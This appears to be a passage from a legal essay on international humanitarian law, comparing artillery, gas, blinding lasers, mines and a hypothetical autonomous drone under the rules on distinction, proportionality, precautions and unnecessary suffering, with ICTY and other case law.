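In another ICTY case, the main evidence concerned existing weapons. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina led the southern part of Operation Storm, the offensive that retook the Krajina in August 1995. The prosecution alleged that his artillery had shelled civilian areas in Knin and three other towns. The towns also contained military targets, so the trial judges had to work out which shells the gunners had aimed at those targets.

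The trial judges assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a lawful target had been aimed at that target, and they counted shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They convicted Gotovina in 2011 and sentenced him to 24 years.

This is a comparative standard, but a different kind from Martić's. The judges wanted to know how much guns normally miss so that they could tell an ordinary error from shelling that had no lawful target. They were not excusing a shell because other guns also miss. They used the standard to test whether the attack fell under sub-paragraph (a).

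It was unclear how the trial judges arrived at 200 metres. Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reproduces the appeal judges' account of the evidence. One witness had put the error of 155-millimetre guns at 18 to 60 metres, but at a range of 14.5 kilometres. Where the trial judges had established the distance, the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther than that from their targets, and accuracy falls with range. A second witness gave 70 to 75 metres for 130-millimetre guns. A third considered 400 metres acceptable for the first shot, and was the only one to give a figure for the Croatian army's rocket launchers, which were less precise than its guns. The trial judges rejected the 400 metres partly because it did not explicitly account for wind speed and air temperature, but they never explained how their own figure accounted for them.

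In November 2012, the Appeals Chamber held that no evidence supported the 200-metre standard, and by three votes to two it overturned the convictions. The prosecution argued that 200 metres was generous to Gotovina and that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any lawful target. The majority replied that even those shells did not prove an unlawful attack without a reliable estimate of error, particularly as the gunners might have been firing at military vehicles passing through Knin. The choice of figure mattered because, by Gotovina's count, a 400-metre standard would have left only 13 impacts unexplained.

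Judge Carmel Agius, dissenting, thought the majority had contradicted itself. It relied partly on a police car that a shell had hit in Knin, which suggested that gunners could strike a moving vehicle. It also accepted that the same guns might miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres, even though the gunners already had the coordinates. The hit on the car may have been luck, but in that case it is poor evidence that the gunners were aiming at cars. Judge Fausto Pocar, who also dissented, objected that the majority had rejected the trial judges' standard without saying what the correct one was. Critics have often repeated this objection, and it seems fair. The majority had good reason to reject a figure that nobody could trace to the evidence, but it left the next court to hear an artillery case with no number to use and little guidance on how to find one.

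The judgment also created an incentive to use less accurate guns, because their crews can more easily explain a distant shell as a miss. Sub-paragraph (b) ought to prevent this, because a gun that often misses by 400 metres may be impossible to direct at a single building in a town. A defendant who relies on a large error to avoid (a) should therefore have to explain why the weapon does not fall under (b), a question the majority did not pursue.

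The two cases are hard to reconcile on the figures alone, and they show that a miss of a given distance has no fixed legal meaning. Martić had claimed that the Orkan's typical error was an ellipse of only 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges noted that nobody had shown how this was calculated, and said that even if it was correct, the trial judges could reasonably have found the rocket incapable of hitting specific targets. Three years later, a trial chamber of the same tribunal treated shells up to 200 metres from a target as acceptable misses. The Orkan's bomblets explain some of the difference, since they would have covered two hectares even if the rocket had gone exactly where its crew aimed it.

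### Hiroshima and Katyr-Yurt

Courts have also used comparisons to condemn a weapon. In *Shimoda v. State*, survivors and bereaved relatives from Hiroshima and Nagasaki sued the Japanese government, arguing that it had wrongly given up their claims against the United States in the peace treaty. The Tokyo District Court ruled against them in December 1963 because it held that individuals could not bring such claims, but it found that the atomic bombings had broken international law.

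The court compared the bombings with the most permissive view of existing practice, held by some lawyers, that it was lawful to bomb a whole area if the military targets in it were close together and strongly defended. The court held that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not such areas, and that a bomb this powerful was equivalent to blind bombing even if the crew aimed it at a military target. It then compared the bomb with poison gas, which treaties already restricted. Because the bomb caused suffering at least as severe, the court thought its use also broke the rule against unnecessary suffering.

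The comparison with gas has the same form as the comparative argument but leads to the opposite conclusion. If a weapon is at least as bad as one that is already forbidden, that is a reason to forbid it too. *Shimoda* was decided by a single national trial court and binds nobody else, but its reasoning shows that a comparison can count against a new weapon as well as for it, depending on the baseline.

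*Isayeva v. Russia*, a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned the bombing of the village of Katyr-Yurt in February 2000. After a large group of Chechen fighters entered the village, Russian aircraft dropped unguided FAB-250 and FAB-500 bombs on it. The attack killed Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces as the family tried to leave. The court found that the bombs had a damage radius of more than 1,000 metres, and that using them in a populated area without first evacuating the civilians was incompatible with the care it expected. It called them indiscriminate weapons, even though they were standard air force stock.

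The judgment is not a direct precedent on Article 51(4). Russia had not declared a state of emergency, so the court applied the peacetime right to life, under which a state may use no more force than is absolutely necessary. Under that test, a court compares the force used with less harmful ways of achieving the same aim, and gives the state no credit for having avoided something worse.

The ICRC (2020) argues that many artillery, mortar and rocket systems in use today are so inaccurate, especially with unguided munitions, that they are difficult to direct at a specific military objective. In *Explosive Weapons With Wide Area Effects*, a report for the same organisation, Giorgou (2022) concludes that armies should not use heavy explosive weapons in populated areas unless they can sufficiently limit the effects. If this is right, a new weapon that is only as accurate as artillery may be just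 as unfit for use in a city.

### A weapon that hits the wrong people

All these weapons were indiscriminate because they landed in the wrong place or damaged too large an area. Wood's drone strikes almost exactly where it aims, but it sometimes selects a secretary as its target. The ICRC holds that the ban on indiscriminate weapons covers both failures, and that a weapon must select targets reliably as well as strike them accurately. The target profile has to describe only military objectives, the sensor has to detect the right features, and the software has to match them to the profile correctly. An error at any of these stages can kill a civilian even when the weapon hits its chosen target.

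This seems the better reading of sub-paragraph (b). A weapon that fires very precisely at people chosen at random could not be directed at a military objective in any useful sense. It is still hard to say how many times a weapon must choose the wrong target before it "cannot be directed" at soldiers.

As with the Orkan, the answer depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose that the command centre contains 40 soldiers and 8 civilians, and that the drone shoots 95% of the soldiers and, as before, half of the civilians. The civilian share of the people it shoots is:

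civilians × error rate ÷ (civilians × error rate + soldiers × detection rate)

In the command centre, civilians are 4 of the 42 people shot, or about 10%. In a street with 10 soldiers and 200 civilians, the same drone would shoot 100 civilians and 9 or 10 soldiers, so more than 90% of the people it shot would be civilians. To bring that share down to 10%, its makers would have to cut its error rate on civilians from 50% to about 0.5%. The drone looks tolerable in Wood's example largely because almost everyone in the building is a soldier.

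The range and the density of the city mattered most for an Orkan crew, while the drone's user has to consider mainly the mix of people and how much the civilians look like fighters. Artillery errors scatter around the target, so people far enough away are fairly safe. A drone may repeatedly hit the same kinds of people by mistake, such as anyone carrying a long tool, anywhere in its search area.

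As Wood points out, the bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a secretary, but the law does not require it to. Its target is the building, which is a military objective, and a guided bomb can be directed at a building accurately. Harm to the civilians inside is incidental, and the commander must weigh it under the proportionality rule. If the drone's targets are the individual people in the building, it must be possible to direct the drone at soldiers and not at civilians, and a drone that shoots half the civilians it encounters cannot be directed that way reliably. The drone could therefore fail a test that the bomb passes, even though it kills half as many civilians.

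That result will seem perverse to many people, and it is the best argument for Wood's view that the whole mission is one attack on the command centre. Gotovina raised a related question on appeal when he complained that the trial judges had assessed the shelling projectile by projectile and not as a whole. The Appeals Chamber decided the case on the evidence about distances and did not settle that question. But if a mission counts as a single attack and the commander may define its target broadly enough, almost any shooting inside the area becomes incidental, including shooting that would be a crime if a soldier did it knowingly.

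The commander's knowledge also matters. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter has not deliberately attacked a civilian. Wood's commander makes no such mistake, because the commander expects the drone to shoot several civilians, without knowing which ones. If a court found the drone indiscriminate in that setting, it could follow *Martić* and infer an attack on civilians from the choice of weapon. A commander who had read test results showing a 50% error rate would find it hard to claim ignorance.

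The ICRC goes further for systems that nobody can understand or predict, and describes using them as "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially concerned about software that keeps learning after activation and about swarms, whose behaviour a commander could forecast only as a set of probabilities. A gunner also knows only roughly where a shell will land, so probability alone cannot be the objection. The objection is much stronger if nobody knows the probabilities, or if they change after launch. Poje could calculate the Orkan's error because its makers had published firing tables. A drone's user would need a similar table of how often the drone misidentifies people in different places, light and clothing. If a weapon rewrites its own targeting rules during the mission, such a table could be out of date before it fires.

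## Proportionality, precautions and the choice between two weapons

Suppose a court accepts that the commander can direct both the bomb and the drone at the command centre, so neither weapon is indiscriminate. The attack must still be proportionate, and the commander must still take feasible precautions. The commander can satisfy either rule while breaking the other, because the rules involve different comparisons.

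### What each rule compares

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I classes disproportionate attacks as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to apply the same test. The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC interprets as excluding speculative or far-off gains. The ICRC also counts indirect harm if a commander could reasonably foresee it, such as a hospital losing electricity after a strike on a power line.

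Under the proportionality test, an attack that kills fifteen civilians may be lawful if it destroys an army's headquarters, while one that kills two may be unlawful if it destroys only a parked lorry. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military gains, so Just Security, an online journal, calls the judgement highly subjective.

Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), on precautions, planners instead compare different ways of carrying out the attack. The choice of "means and methods" includes the time of day, and planners may consider military as well as humanitarian needs in judging what is feasible. Article 57(3) extends the comparison to targets. If several would give a similar advantage, planners must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander should therefore cut a cable outside the city rather than bomb the command centre if either would silence it for the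 same length of time.

The two rules can be written roughly as follows:

proportionality: civilian harm expected from the attack ≤ the most harm its military advantage can justify

precautions: civilian harm expected from the attack ≤ civilian harm expected from any other feasible way of gaining a similar advantage

According to Just Security, precautions are the more protective rule in practice. This is plausible because two officers can agree that five deaths are fewer than ten even if they disagree about whether ten are too many.

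### The reasonable commander

Both rules depend on what the commander could expect before the attack, so a court cannot judge an attack by the death toll alone. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue, so he had the people of Finnmark removed and their houses burned, but the pursuit did not come. In 1948, in the Hostages Case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton destruction because the danger had seemed real to him at the time, though it convicted him of other crimes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that under what lawyers now call the Rendulic Rule, a court judges commanders on their assessment of the information reasonably available when they decided.

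A commander's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. In 2003, the ICTY's trial judges in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Lawyers usually call this imaginary person the reasonable commander. If the commander reasonably expects four civilian deaths and nine people die because visitors arrived unannounced, the attack may still have been lawful. Launching an attack that the commander expects to cause far too many deaths is unlawful even if, by luck, nobody dies. The actual result matters only as evidence of whether the commander's analysis was reasonable.

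The standard therefore varies with what attackers can see and hear. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew firing on it from a distance. The infantry can hear screams and see that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight, so the law expects them to hold fire in cases where the crew could not have known he was wounded.

Commanders have a duty to gather information, so judging them on what was available need not reward ignorance. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that an army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment but must use the most effective means reasonably available to it. Bombing a target on the mere suspicion that it is military violates distinction. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 on this ground.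 The attackers traced satellite phones, which do not necessarily stay with their owners, and reportedly struck without firm knowledge of who was in the building.

A commander using an autonomous weapon needs to know how it fails. Legal experts at a workshop that Bruun and colleagues organised thought users should know which people and objects the weapon could fire at and the risk that it will misidentify targets. They did not think users needed deep technical knowledge of the software.

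### The command centre with different numbers

Wood applies both rules. The bomb is within the assumed proportionality limit of twenty civilian deaths. The drone, a small quadcopter with a gun, would do less harm, so it must be within the limit too, and the precautions rule makes using the bomb unlawful. Wood calls the figures purely illustrative.

The table changes the numbers, using the higher end of each range. It leaves out distinction and assumes that each option would give a similar military advantage. The commander may always call off the attack.

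| Situation | Most deaths the advantage can justify | Bomb | Drone | Other option | Lawful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood's example | 20 | 10 | 5 | None | Drone |
| A much less important target | 4 | 10 | 5 | None | None |
| A target of middling importance | 7 | 10 | 5 | None | Drone |
| An attack at night is feasible | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1, at night | Night attack |
| The army needs the drone for another mission | 20 | 10 | Unavailable | None | Bomb |

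In the second case, even the drone exceeds the limit, though that may depend on how the commander reads Wood's forecast of three to five deaths. The drone just passes if the commander plans for four deaths but fails if the plan is for five. The Protocol does not specify whether "expected" harm is an average or a credible worst case. But Wood uses the top of the range for the bomb, so it would be consistent to do the same for the drone.

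In the third case, a law-abiding army without the drone would have left the command centre alone and killed nobody there. With the drone, it may attack and kill five people. That is five fewer than the bomb would have killed, but using the bomb would have been unlawful. More precise weapons can therefore increase the number of lawful attacks, and with it the number of civilians killed, even if every commander obeys the law.

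In the fourth case, using the drone by day would be proportionate but would fail the precautions test, because attacking at night is feasible and would kill only one person. This assumes the night attack would achieve much the same thing. It might not if the senior officers went home in the evening, and the commander would then have a reason to attack by day. Wood allows an exception in the fifth case. If the army must keep the drone intact for a different mission, using it here may not be feasible, and dropping the bomb may be permissible.

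The inference from the bomb to the drone also depends on the two weapons doing the same job. In Wood's example, the military advantage comes from destroying the command centre, but a quadcopter with a gun cannot destroy a building full of radios and computers. This makes little difference if the staff matter most. But if the equipment matters more, killing the staff alone might justify only four civilian deaths. The drone would then be disproportionate even though it kills half as many civilians as the bomb, which would still be proportionate.

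The drone Wood describes may even fail the precautions test. It recognises uniforms very reliably, and Wood expects it to kill every soldier in the building that way. Its errors come from weapon recognition, which mistakes a mop or broom for a rifle and a telephone receiver for a pistol. If the commander could set the drone to fire only at people in uniform, it would still kill the soldiers but spare most or all of the civilians, and leaving weapon recognition on would be hard to defend. A commander who compares the drone only with the bomb will miss the uniform-only option.

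A human operator could also prevent many of these mistakes by looking at the camera feed. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. The rules may therefore require a commander to use a remotely controlled drone if one is available, because its operator can intervene before it fires. The rules may also require a commander choosing between two autonomous weapons to use the one that a person can stop quickly.

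### Whether the commander attacks the civilians

These calculations count a civilian whom the drone mistakes for a soldier as incidental harm, like a civilian who dies in an explosion. Critics argue that shooting that civilian is a direct attack on them. If they are right, the shooting cannot be made lawful by a favourable calculation.

Wood answers by asking who broke the law, and when. Wood argues that the commander could not have broken it at launch, because the commander sent the drone against a military objective. Nor, in Wood's view, could the breach have occurred when the drone fired, because only people attack and weapons only "execute processes".

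Wood is right that a machine cannot break the law, and the ICRC agrees that humans always make the decision to launch an attack, but that doesn't mean the commander has attacked only the building. Someone who rigs a shotgun to a door has attacked whoever opens it, even though the shotgun is not an agent and its owner may be miles away. The ICRC points out that several rules usually applied to attacks apply to a mine as soon as someone lays it. So what the commander has attacked may depend on what the drone will fire at, and this commander knows it will fire at cleaners holding mops.

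Wood's view that such deaths are incidental has some support. Quéguiner counts victims of mistaken identification as collateral casualties, alongside people who die because they are near a lawful target. The law also allows raids by soldiers, although experienced commanders know that soldiers may shoot the wrong person in a dark corridor. But a soldier can still look again and hold fire. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Most experts at Bruun and colleagues' workshop thought that programming "doubt" into a weapon could supplement a human evaluation but should not replace it. Nobody makes that evaluation for Wood's drone after launch.

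Wood's commander cannot call the deaths an accident either. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that harm does not violate IHL if it results from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the attacker took due care. The commander has foreseen the errors and knows which objects will cause them.

But foreseeing civilian deaths cannot by itself make the drone unlawful, or the bomb would be unlawful too. Wood notes, however, that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would treat bombing the command centre as a breach of distinction, because the attacker knows it will kill the civilians inside. Wood objects that an army could then protect any target by forcing civilians into it. A more basic problem is that the proportionality rule presupposes that commanders may sometimes attack while expecting civilian deaths. It would have little left to regulate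 if expecting them were already a violation. The better argument against the drone is that the commander knows it will select civilians as targets.

The ICRC's case against the drone begins with the argument, in a position paper reissued in March 2026, that distinction, proportionality and precautions all presuppose "context-specific human judgement". In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base may be a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if the thief only wants to sell them. A sensor would detect the same movements in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

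The ICRC therefore insists that every possible strike be lawful. In its example, a weapon is programmed to attack troop carriers, and activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack. By the same reasoning, sending a drone into a building where mops will trigger a strike would also be indiscriminate, however much harm the bomb would have done.

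But the requirement of human judgement does not by itself rule out Wood's drone. The commander has considered this building, its military value, the people who usually work there and the mistakes the drone is likely to make. Many artillery officers know less about their targets. Nobody has assessed each person the drone will shoot, but this is a defect only if each shooting is a separate attack. The ICRC's conclusion therefore depends mostly on its definition of an attack. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom see no legal bar to making these judgements well in advance, provided the decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable for them.

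The ICRC is more flexible about proportionality. It allows a commander to assess the military advantage of several strikes together if they are meant to destroy a single composite objective, such as an air-defence system. A command centre might qualify, in which case the ICRC could accept Wood's proportionality calculation and still reject the drone because some of its strikes would hit civilians.

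Wood's argument is convincing on proportionality and precautions if the bomb and the drone are the only options and would do the same job. It is much weaker on distinction, because even if machines are not agents, we still have to determine what their users have attacked. A drone that fired only at uniforms would be easier to defend. It would still make mistakes, but the commander would no longer send it in expecting it to shoot several cleaners and secretaries.

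Even that drone would have a problem that the bomb avoids, because it moves from room to room and gives soldiers time to surrender, while a bomb kills everyone at once. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would break this rule. Yet Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier in the building. Elsewhere in the article, Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and abandoned weapons, and mentions South Korean defence systems whose makers claim this ability. The drone would need the same ability, or the soldiers inside could not surrender to it.

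### Whether armies must use their most precise weapons

If the commander may not drop the bomb when a drone would kill fewer people, armies with guided weapons might seem to be barred from using unguided ones. Many armies have already shifted towards guided weapons, which made up about 9% of air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War and about two-thirds of the munitions used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Precision air warfare and the law of armed conflict*, Markham and Schmitt (2013) attribute the dominance of precision attack partly to changing expectations about civilian harm.

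This practice alone does not create a customary rule, because states must also believe that the law requires it. Armies have strong military reasons to prefer guided weapons. In the Second World War, American B-17 bombers needed about 9,000 bombs for a good chance of destroying one small target. *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage* (2003), a thesis on whether the law requires guided weapons, considered such a rule unlikely to develop. It also argued that whether a weapon is available depends partly on the army's need to sustain a long campaign.

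Suppose an army has ten guided bombs and must attack thirty targets before more bombs arrive. Ten of the targets are in a city, where each unguided bomb would kill six more civilians than a guided one. The other twenty are isolated depots with no civilians nearby. If the army used its guided bombs on the first ten depots, it would have to attack the city targets with unguided bombs, and sixty more civilians would die. A rule that commanders must always use the most precise weapon they have could therefore cause more civilian deaths. But if the army had a thousand guided bombs, it could not justify dropping an unguided one on the city by saying that guided bombs were scarce.

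The most defensible position is that there is no general duty to use precise weapons, but that Article 57 can require a commander to use one in a particular attack. Quéguiner considers it much too restrictive to reduce the choice of means and methods to accurate bombing in densely populated areas. Accuracy is only one way to reduce harm. A large guided bomb may kill more people than a small unguided one, and precision doesn't protect civilians when a guided bomb is aimed at the wrong house. A commander must reduce civilian harm as far as feasible, which sometimes means choosing a smaller warhead or waiting until the street is empty.

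Some object that this imposes stricter duties on well-equipped armies than on poor ones. It does, because duties depend on what a force can feasibly do, which is also why infantry in a trench have stricter duties towards the wounded than a distant helicopter crew. The poorer army must still obey the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, so lacking guided weapons does not entitle it to shell a city blindly. It may have to give up attacks that a better-equipped army could lawfully make.

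A more serious difficulty is that a government can affect what is feasible long before any attack. Article 57(2) applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and they can choose only from the weapons they have. The duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1) is wider because it covers military operations in general, but Quéguiner describes these as activities such as troop movements and manoeuvres, which do not obviously include buying weapons. A government that could afford guided bombs but bought only unguided ones might therefore leave its commanders with no better option, and the precautions rule would give them little reason to refuse to use the unguided bombs.

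## How gas, mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers were judged

The rule on precautions can oblige a commander to use the less harmful of two weapons, but only if the army owns both. A treaty ban removes a weapon from that choice, and many states have given up poison gas, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. In each case, someone argued that the weapon was no worse than the ones armies would keep using, and often gave figures that we can check.

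### The rule against unnecessary suffering

Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers as well as civilians. It prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002), in *New wars, new weapons?*, trace the idea to a Russian bullet. The 1863 version exploded when it hit something hard, and in 1867 its makers modified it to explode inside a human body as well. The Tsar saw the danger to troops and invited other states to a conference, which produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its parties gave up explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that a weapon goes beyond this aim if it needlessly worsens the wounds of disabled men.

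The rule therefore compares a weapon's harm with the least harm that would do the job, not with the harm that armies already do. In 1996 the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". A weapon that hurts less than an artillery shell could still break the rule, and a weapon with terrible effects may pass if nothing milder would work. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) gives the example of anti-tank weapons, which often kill or badly injure the crew. A weapon too weak to do that might not stop the tank.

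States disagree about how to apply the rule. According to the ICRC, many weigh the suffering a weapon causes against its military advantage, and some also ask whether another weapon was available. The second approach is stricter, because a weapon whose advantage justifies the suffering may still be unlawful if one that causes less suffering would bring the same advantage.

### Haldane's defence of gas

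At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells. He thought it illogical to object to choking men with gas when navies could torpedo a ship at midnight and leave hundreds of sailors to drown. Most of the other states adopted the ban anyway, but it covered only projectiles, and so did not apply to the chlorine that the German army released from cylinders in April 1915.

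The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the First World War, made a fuller case for gas. In *Callinicus* (1925), he wrote that mustard gas had caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000, or about 1 in 40, died and only about 700 became permanently unfit, while shells killed one in three of the people they put out of action. Haldane had been wounded, buried alive and asphyxiated, and thought a septic shell wound was by far the worst of these experiences. He was scathing about the politicians at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, who had agreed to ban mustard gas but keep bayonets, shells and incendiary bombs.

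Haldane also compared gas with explosives for attacking London. In March 1918 the Germans had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into about twenty square miles near Cambrai, an area the size of central London, causing 4,500 casualties and 50 deaths. He guessed that the same bombardment of London would cause ten times as many casualties if the residents had gas masks. At the Cambrai death rate, about 500 people would die. He expected 150,000 high-explosive shells to kill tens of thousands.

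Death rates per casualty don't show on their own whether gas saves lives, because they leave out how many casualties each weapon causes. A person hit by a shell was about 13 times as likely to die as a person injured by mustard gas (1/3 ÷ 1/40 ≈ 13). Gas therefore saves lives only if it causes fewer than 13 times as many casualties as the shells it replaces, and Haldane's whole case for mustard gas was that it disabled people in enormous numbers. The London estimate avoids this problem because it compares equal numbers of shells.

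Haldane's argument for gas still faces the problem that a new weapon may be used alongside older ones instead of replacing them. In the future battle he describes, guns soak thirty miles of front in mustard gas, and then tanks advance "behind the usual barrage of high explosive shells", so the gas doesn't replace any of the explosives. Haldane thought gas would still save lives by shortening the war. That is possible, but his casualty figures are not evidence for it.

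The low death rate also depended on masks. All 50 men who died near Cambrai had taken theirs off too soon, according to Haldane, whereas the chlorine clouds of 1915 had killed at least a quarter of their casualties. Londoners had no masks, and Haldane wanted the government to consider issuing them, though he thought gas would probably do less damage than explosives even to an unprotected town.

Of Haldane's arguments, his reply to the worry about future gases has held up least well. He argued that chemists already knew most of the simple volatile poisons, and that masks would probably stop any new ones. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which is far deadlier than mustard gas and can kill through the skin. Haldane had compared one gas with shells, but an army free to use mustard gas would also have been free to develop deadlier ones.

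The Washington ban never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, did. It prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It allowed states to keep stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession too, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

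Haldane had a better case for tear gas. In 1915 the Germans used it in the Argonne to capture about 2,400 French soldiers, nearly all unwounded but temporarily blind. Banning such a weapon while allowing shellfire does seem to lead to more deaths. But the attack worked because the French had no goggles. Haldane said war would be humane if armies agreed to wear no eye protection and fire only tear gas, and he admitted that they were unlikely to agree. Once soldiers have goggles, an army is more likely to use tear gas alongside other weapons than in place of them.

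### Is it better to be blinded than killed?

In the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could burn an enemy's retina from a distance. Defenders of these weapons argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. Coupland, a surgeon at the ICRC, replied that this was the wrong comparison, because ordinary weapons do not kill everyone they hit.

In data that the ICRC collected on recent wars, at most about 22% of people hit by bullets and fragments died before reaching a hospital, and about 5% of the rest died afterwards. At those rates, about 26 of every 100 soldiers hit would die, and most of the survivors would have wounds that surgeons know how to treat. A laser that worked as intended would blind all 100, and no treatment could restore their sight.

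Some people would still choose the laser. Leaving aside survivors' other injuries, it does less harm than a bullet if going blind is less than about a quarter as bad as dying. Many blind people would say blindness is less bad than that. Counting the other injuries would help the laser's case, since some soldiers who survive a bullet lose a leg. Coupland adds the shock of sudden blindness and the effect on a society whose soldiers come home blind. These make the comparison harder but don't settle it.

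The comparison again assumes that the new weapon replaces the old one. Coupland warns that armies would use supposedly non-lethal weapons alongside ordinary ones, to "soften" a target. A blinded soldier can't take cover or see where to surrender. If the army then shoots the people it has blinded, it kills more of them than it would have without the laser.

States banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. Some governments wanted to ban battlefield lasers altogether. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare*, the United States defeated that proposal by pointing out that soldiers use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, which reduces the danger to civilians. The protocol they adopted covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. So a comparison influenced the treaty,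 which let militaries keep using lasers that made other weapons more accurate.

### A baseline from hospital records

Coupland thought states banned weapons because they found them abhorrent, without being able to say exactly why. They also tended to ban particular technologies, and manufacturers could get round such bans. The Hague Declaration of 1899 outlawed dum-dum bullets, whose exposed lead tips spread on impact and make large wounds, but a faster bullet of a legal design can make wounds just as large.

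In 1997 the ICRC published the results of the SIrUS Project, named after superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. Coupland and a group of experts used military publications and the ICRC's records of 26,636 war-wounded patients to work out what bullets, shells and bombs normally do to people. They then proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably leads to any of the following:

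1. a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
2. death in the field for more than 25% of the people it hits, or in hospital for more than 5%;
3. grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification;
4. effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Poison gas and germ weapons meet the first criterion, and blinding lasers meet the first and fourth. Dum-dum bullets meet the third. Anti-personnel mines that explode underfoot meet the first three because they reliably take off a foot or a leg. The project condemned the weapons that states had already banned, along with mines, which they were about to ban.

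Coupland reversed the comparative argument by treating a weapon as suspect if it was worse than existing ones. Coupland also said explicitly that the project did not judge any weapon to be acceptable.

The numbers were less objective than they appeared. Among patients with bullet wounds who reached an ICRC hospital within a day, 4.6% died. With 2,706 such patients, chance alone could move that figure by about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the 5% limit is within the margin of error for an ordinary rifle. The third criterion has no percentage. Since 9.9% of the bullet wounds were grade 3, a strict reader could use that criterion to ban rifles, which was plainly not the intention.

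The experts had also chosen the baseline. Armies all over the world were using anti-personnel mines, but the project left them out of its "conventional weapons" because their effects were different. If it had included them, losing a leg would have counted as a normal effect of war. The project had good reasons to leave mines out, but they came from a judgement about mines rather than from the hospital records.

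In January 2001, experts discussed the project at a meeting in Switzerland. Daoust (2001), in *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*, lists twenty participating states, including the United States, Russia and China. Some experts criticised the Red Cross wound classification, but the legal objection was more serious. The project measured suffering but not whether it was militarily necessary, and so "provided only half the equation", as McClelland (2003) puts it in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. Coupland had already allowed for military necessity in one case, by exempting anti-tank weapons, which kill too many people to meet the second criterion. The states did not broadly accept the proposals, and the ICRC withdrew them.

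### What weapons reviewers compare

Article 36 requires legal reviews only for new weapons. McClelland, who reviewed land weapons for the British army, explains that "new" means new to the state acquiring the weapon. A second-hand gun therefore needs a review, but a gun already in service when the state joined the Protocol does not. An upgrade needs a review if it changes what the weapon can do.

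The article does not allow reviewers to approve an unlawful weapon because it is better than its predecessor, but they do compare weapons. When Hays Parks, for many years the US Army's leading expert on the law of war, reviewed a combat shotgun, he compared it with high-velocity rifles at close range and described how the shotgun could reduce the risk to civilians. Daoust and colleagues want every review to consider whether another weapon could serve the same purpose, and what would happen if the new one spread to other armies.

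The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews bases the amount of checking a new weapon needs on how its effects compare with those of existing weapons. If it injures people in much the same way as lawful weapons, reviewers look at the size of the wounds, the likely death rate and any disability specific to its design. If its effects are different, they should also find out whether doctors would recognise the injuries and could treat them in a reasonably equipped hospital. These are mostly Coupland's criteria without the numerical limits.

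Such a review would probably find little wrong with the wounds caused by Wood's drone, which shoots people with an ordinary gun. The difficulty is whom it shoots, which depends on where the army sends it. The guide says a review should cover the tactics and rules of engagement soldiers will follow when using a weapon. McClelland thinks a review should cover neither, because commanders write rules of engagement for each operation and nobody can predict them. On McClelland's view, a reviewer might approve the drone without knowing whether it would fight in trenches or in offices.

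The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reports that fewer than twenty governments are known to carry out these reviews. The U.S. Department of Defense conducts them as a matter of policy, although the United States has not ratified the Protocol.

### Mines that switch themselves off

An ordinary anti-personnel mine can kill a farmer decades after a war ends. In the 1990s the United States and some other governments argued that better mines would solve this problem. In May 1996 states agreed on a standard for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand of those scattered still worked after 120 days.

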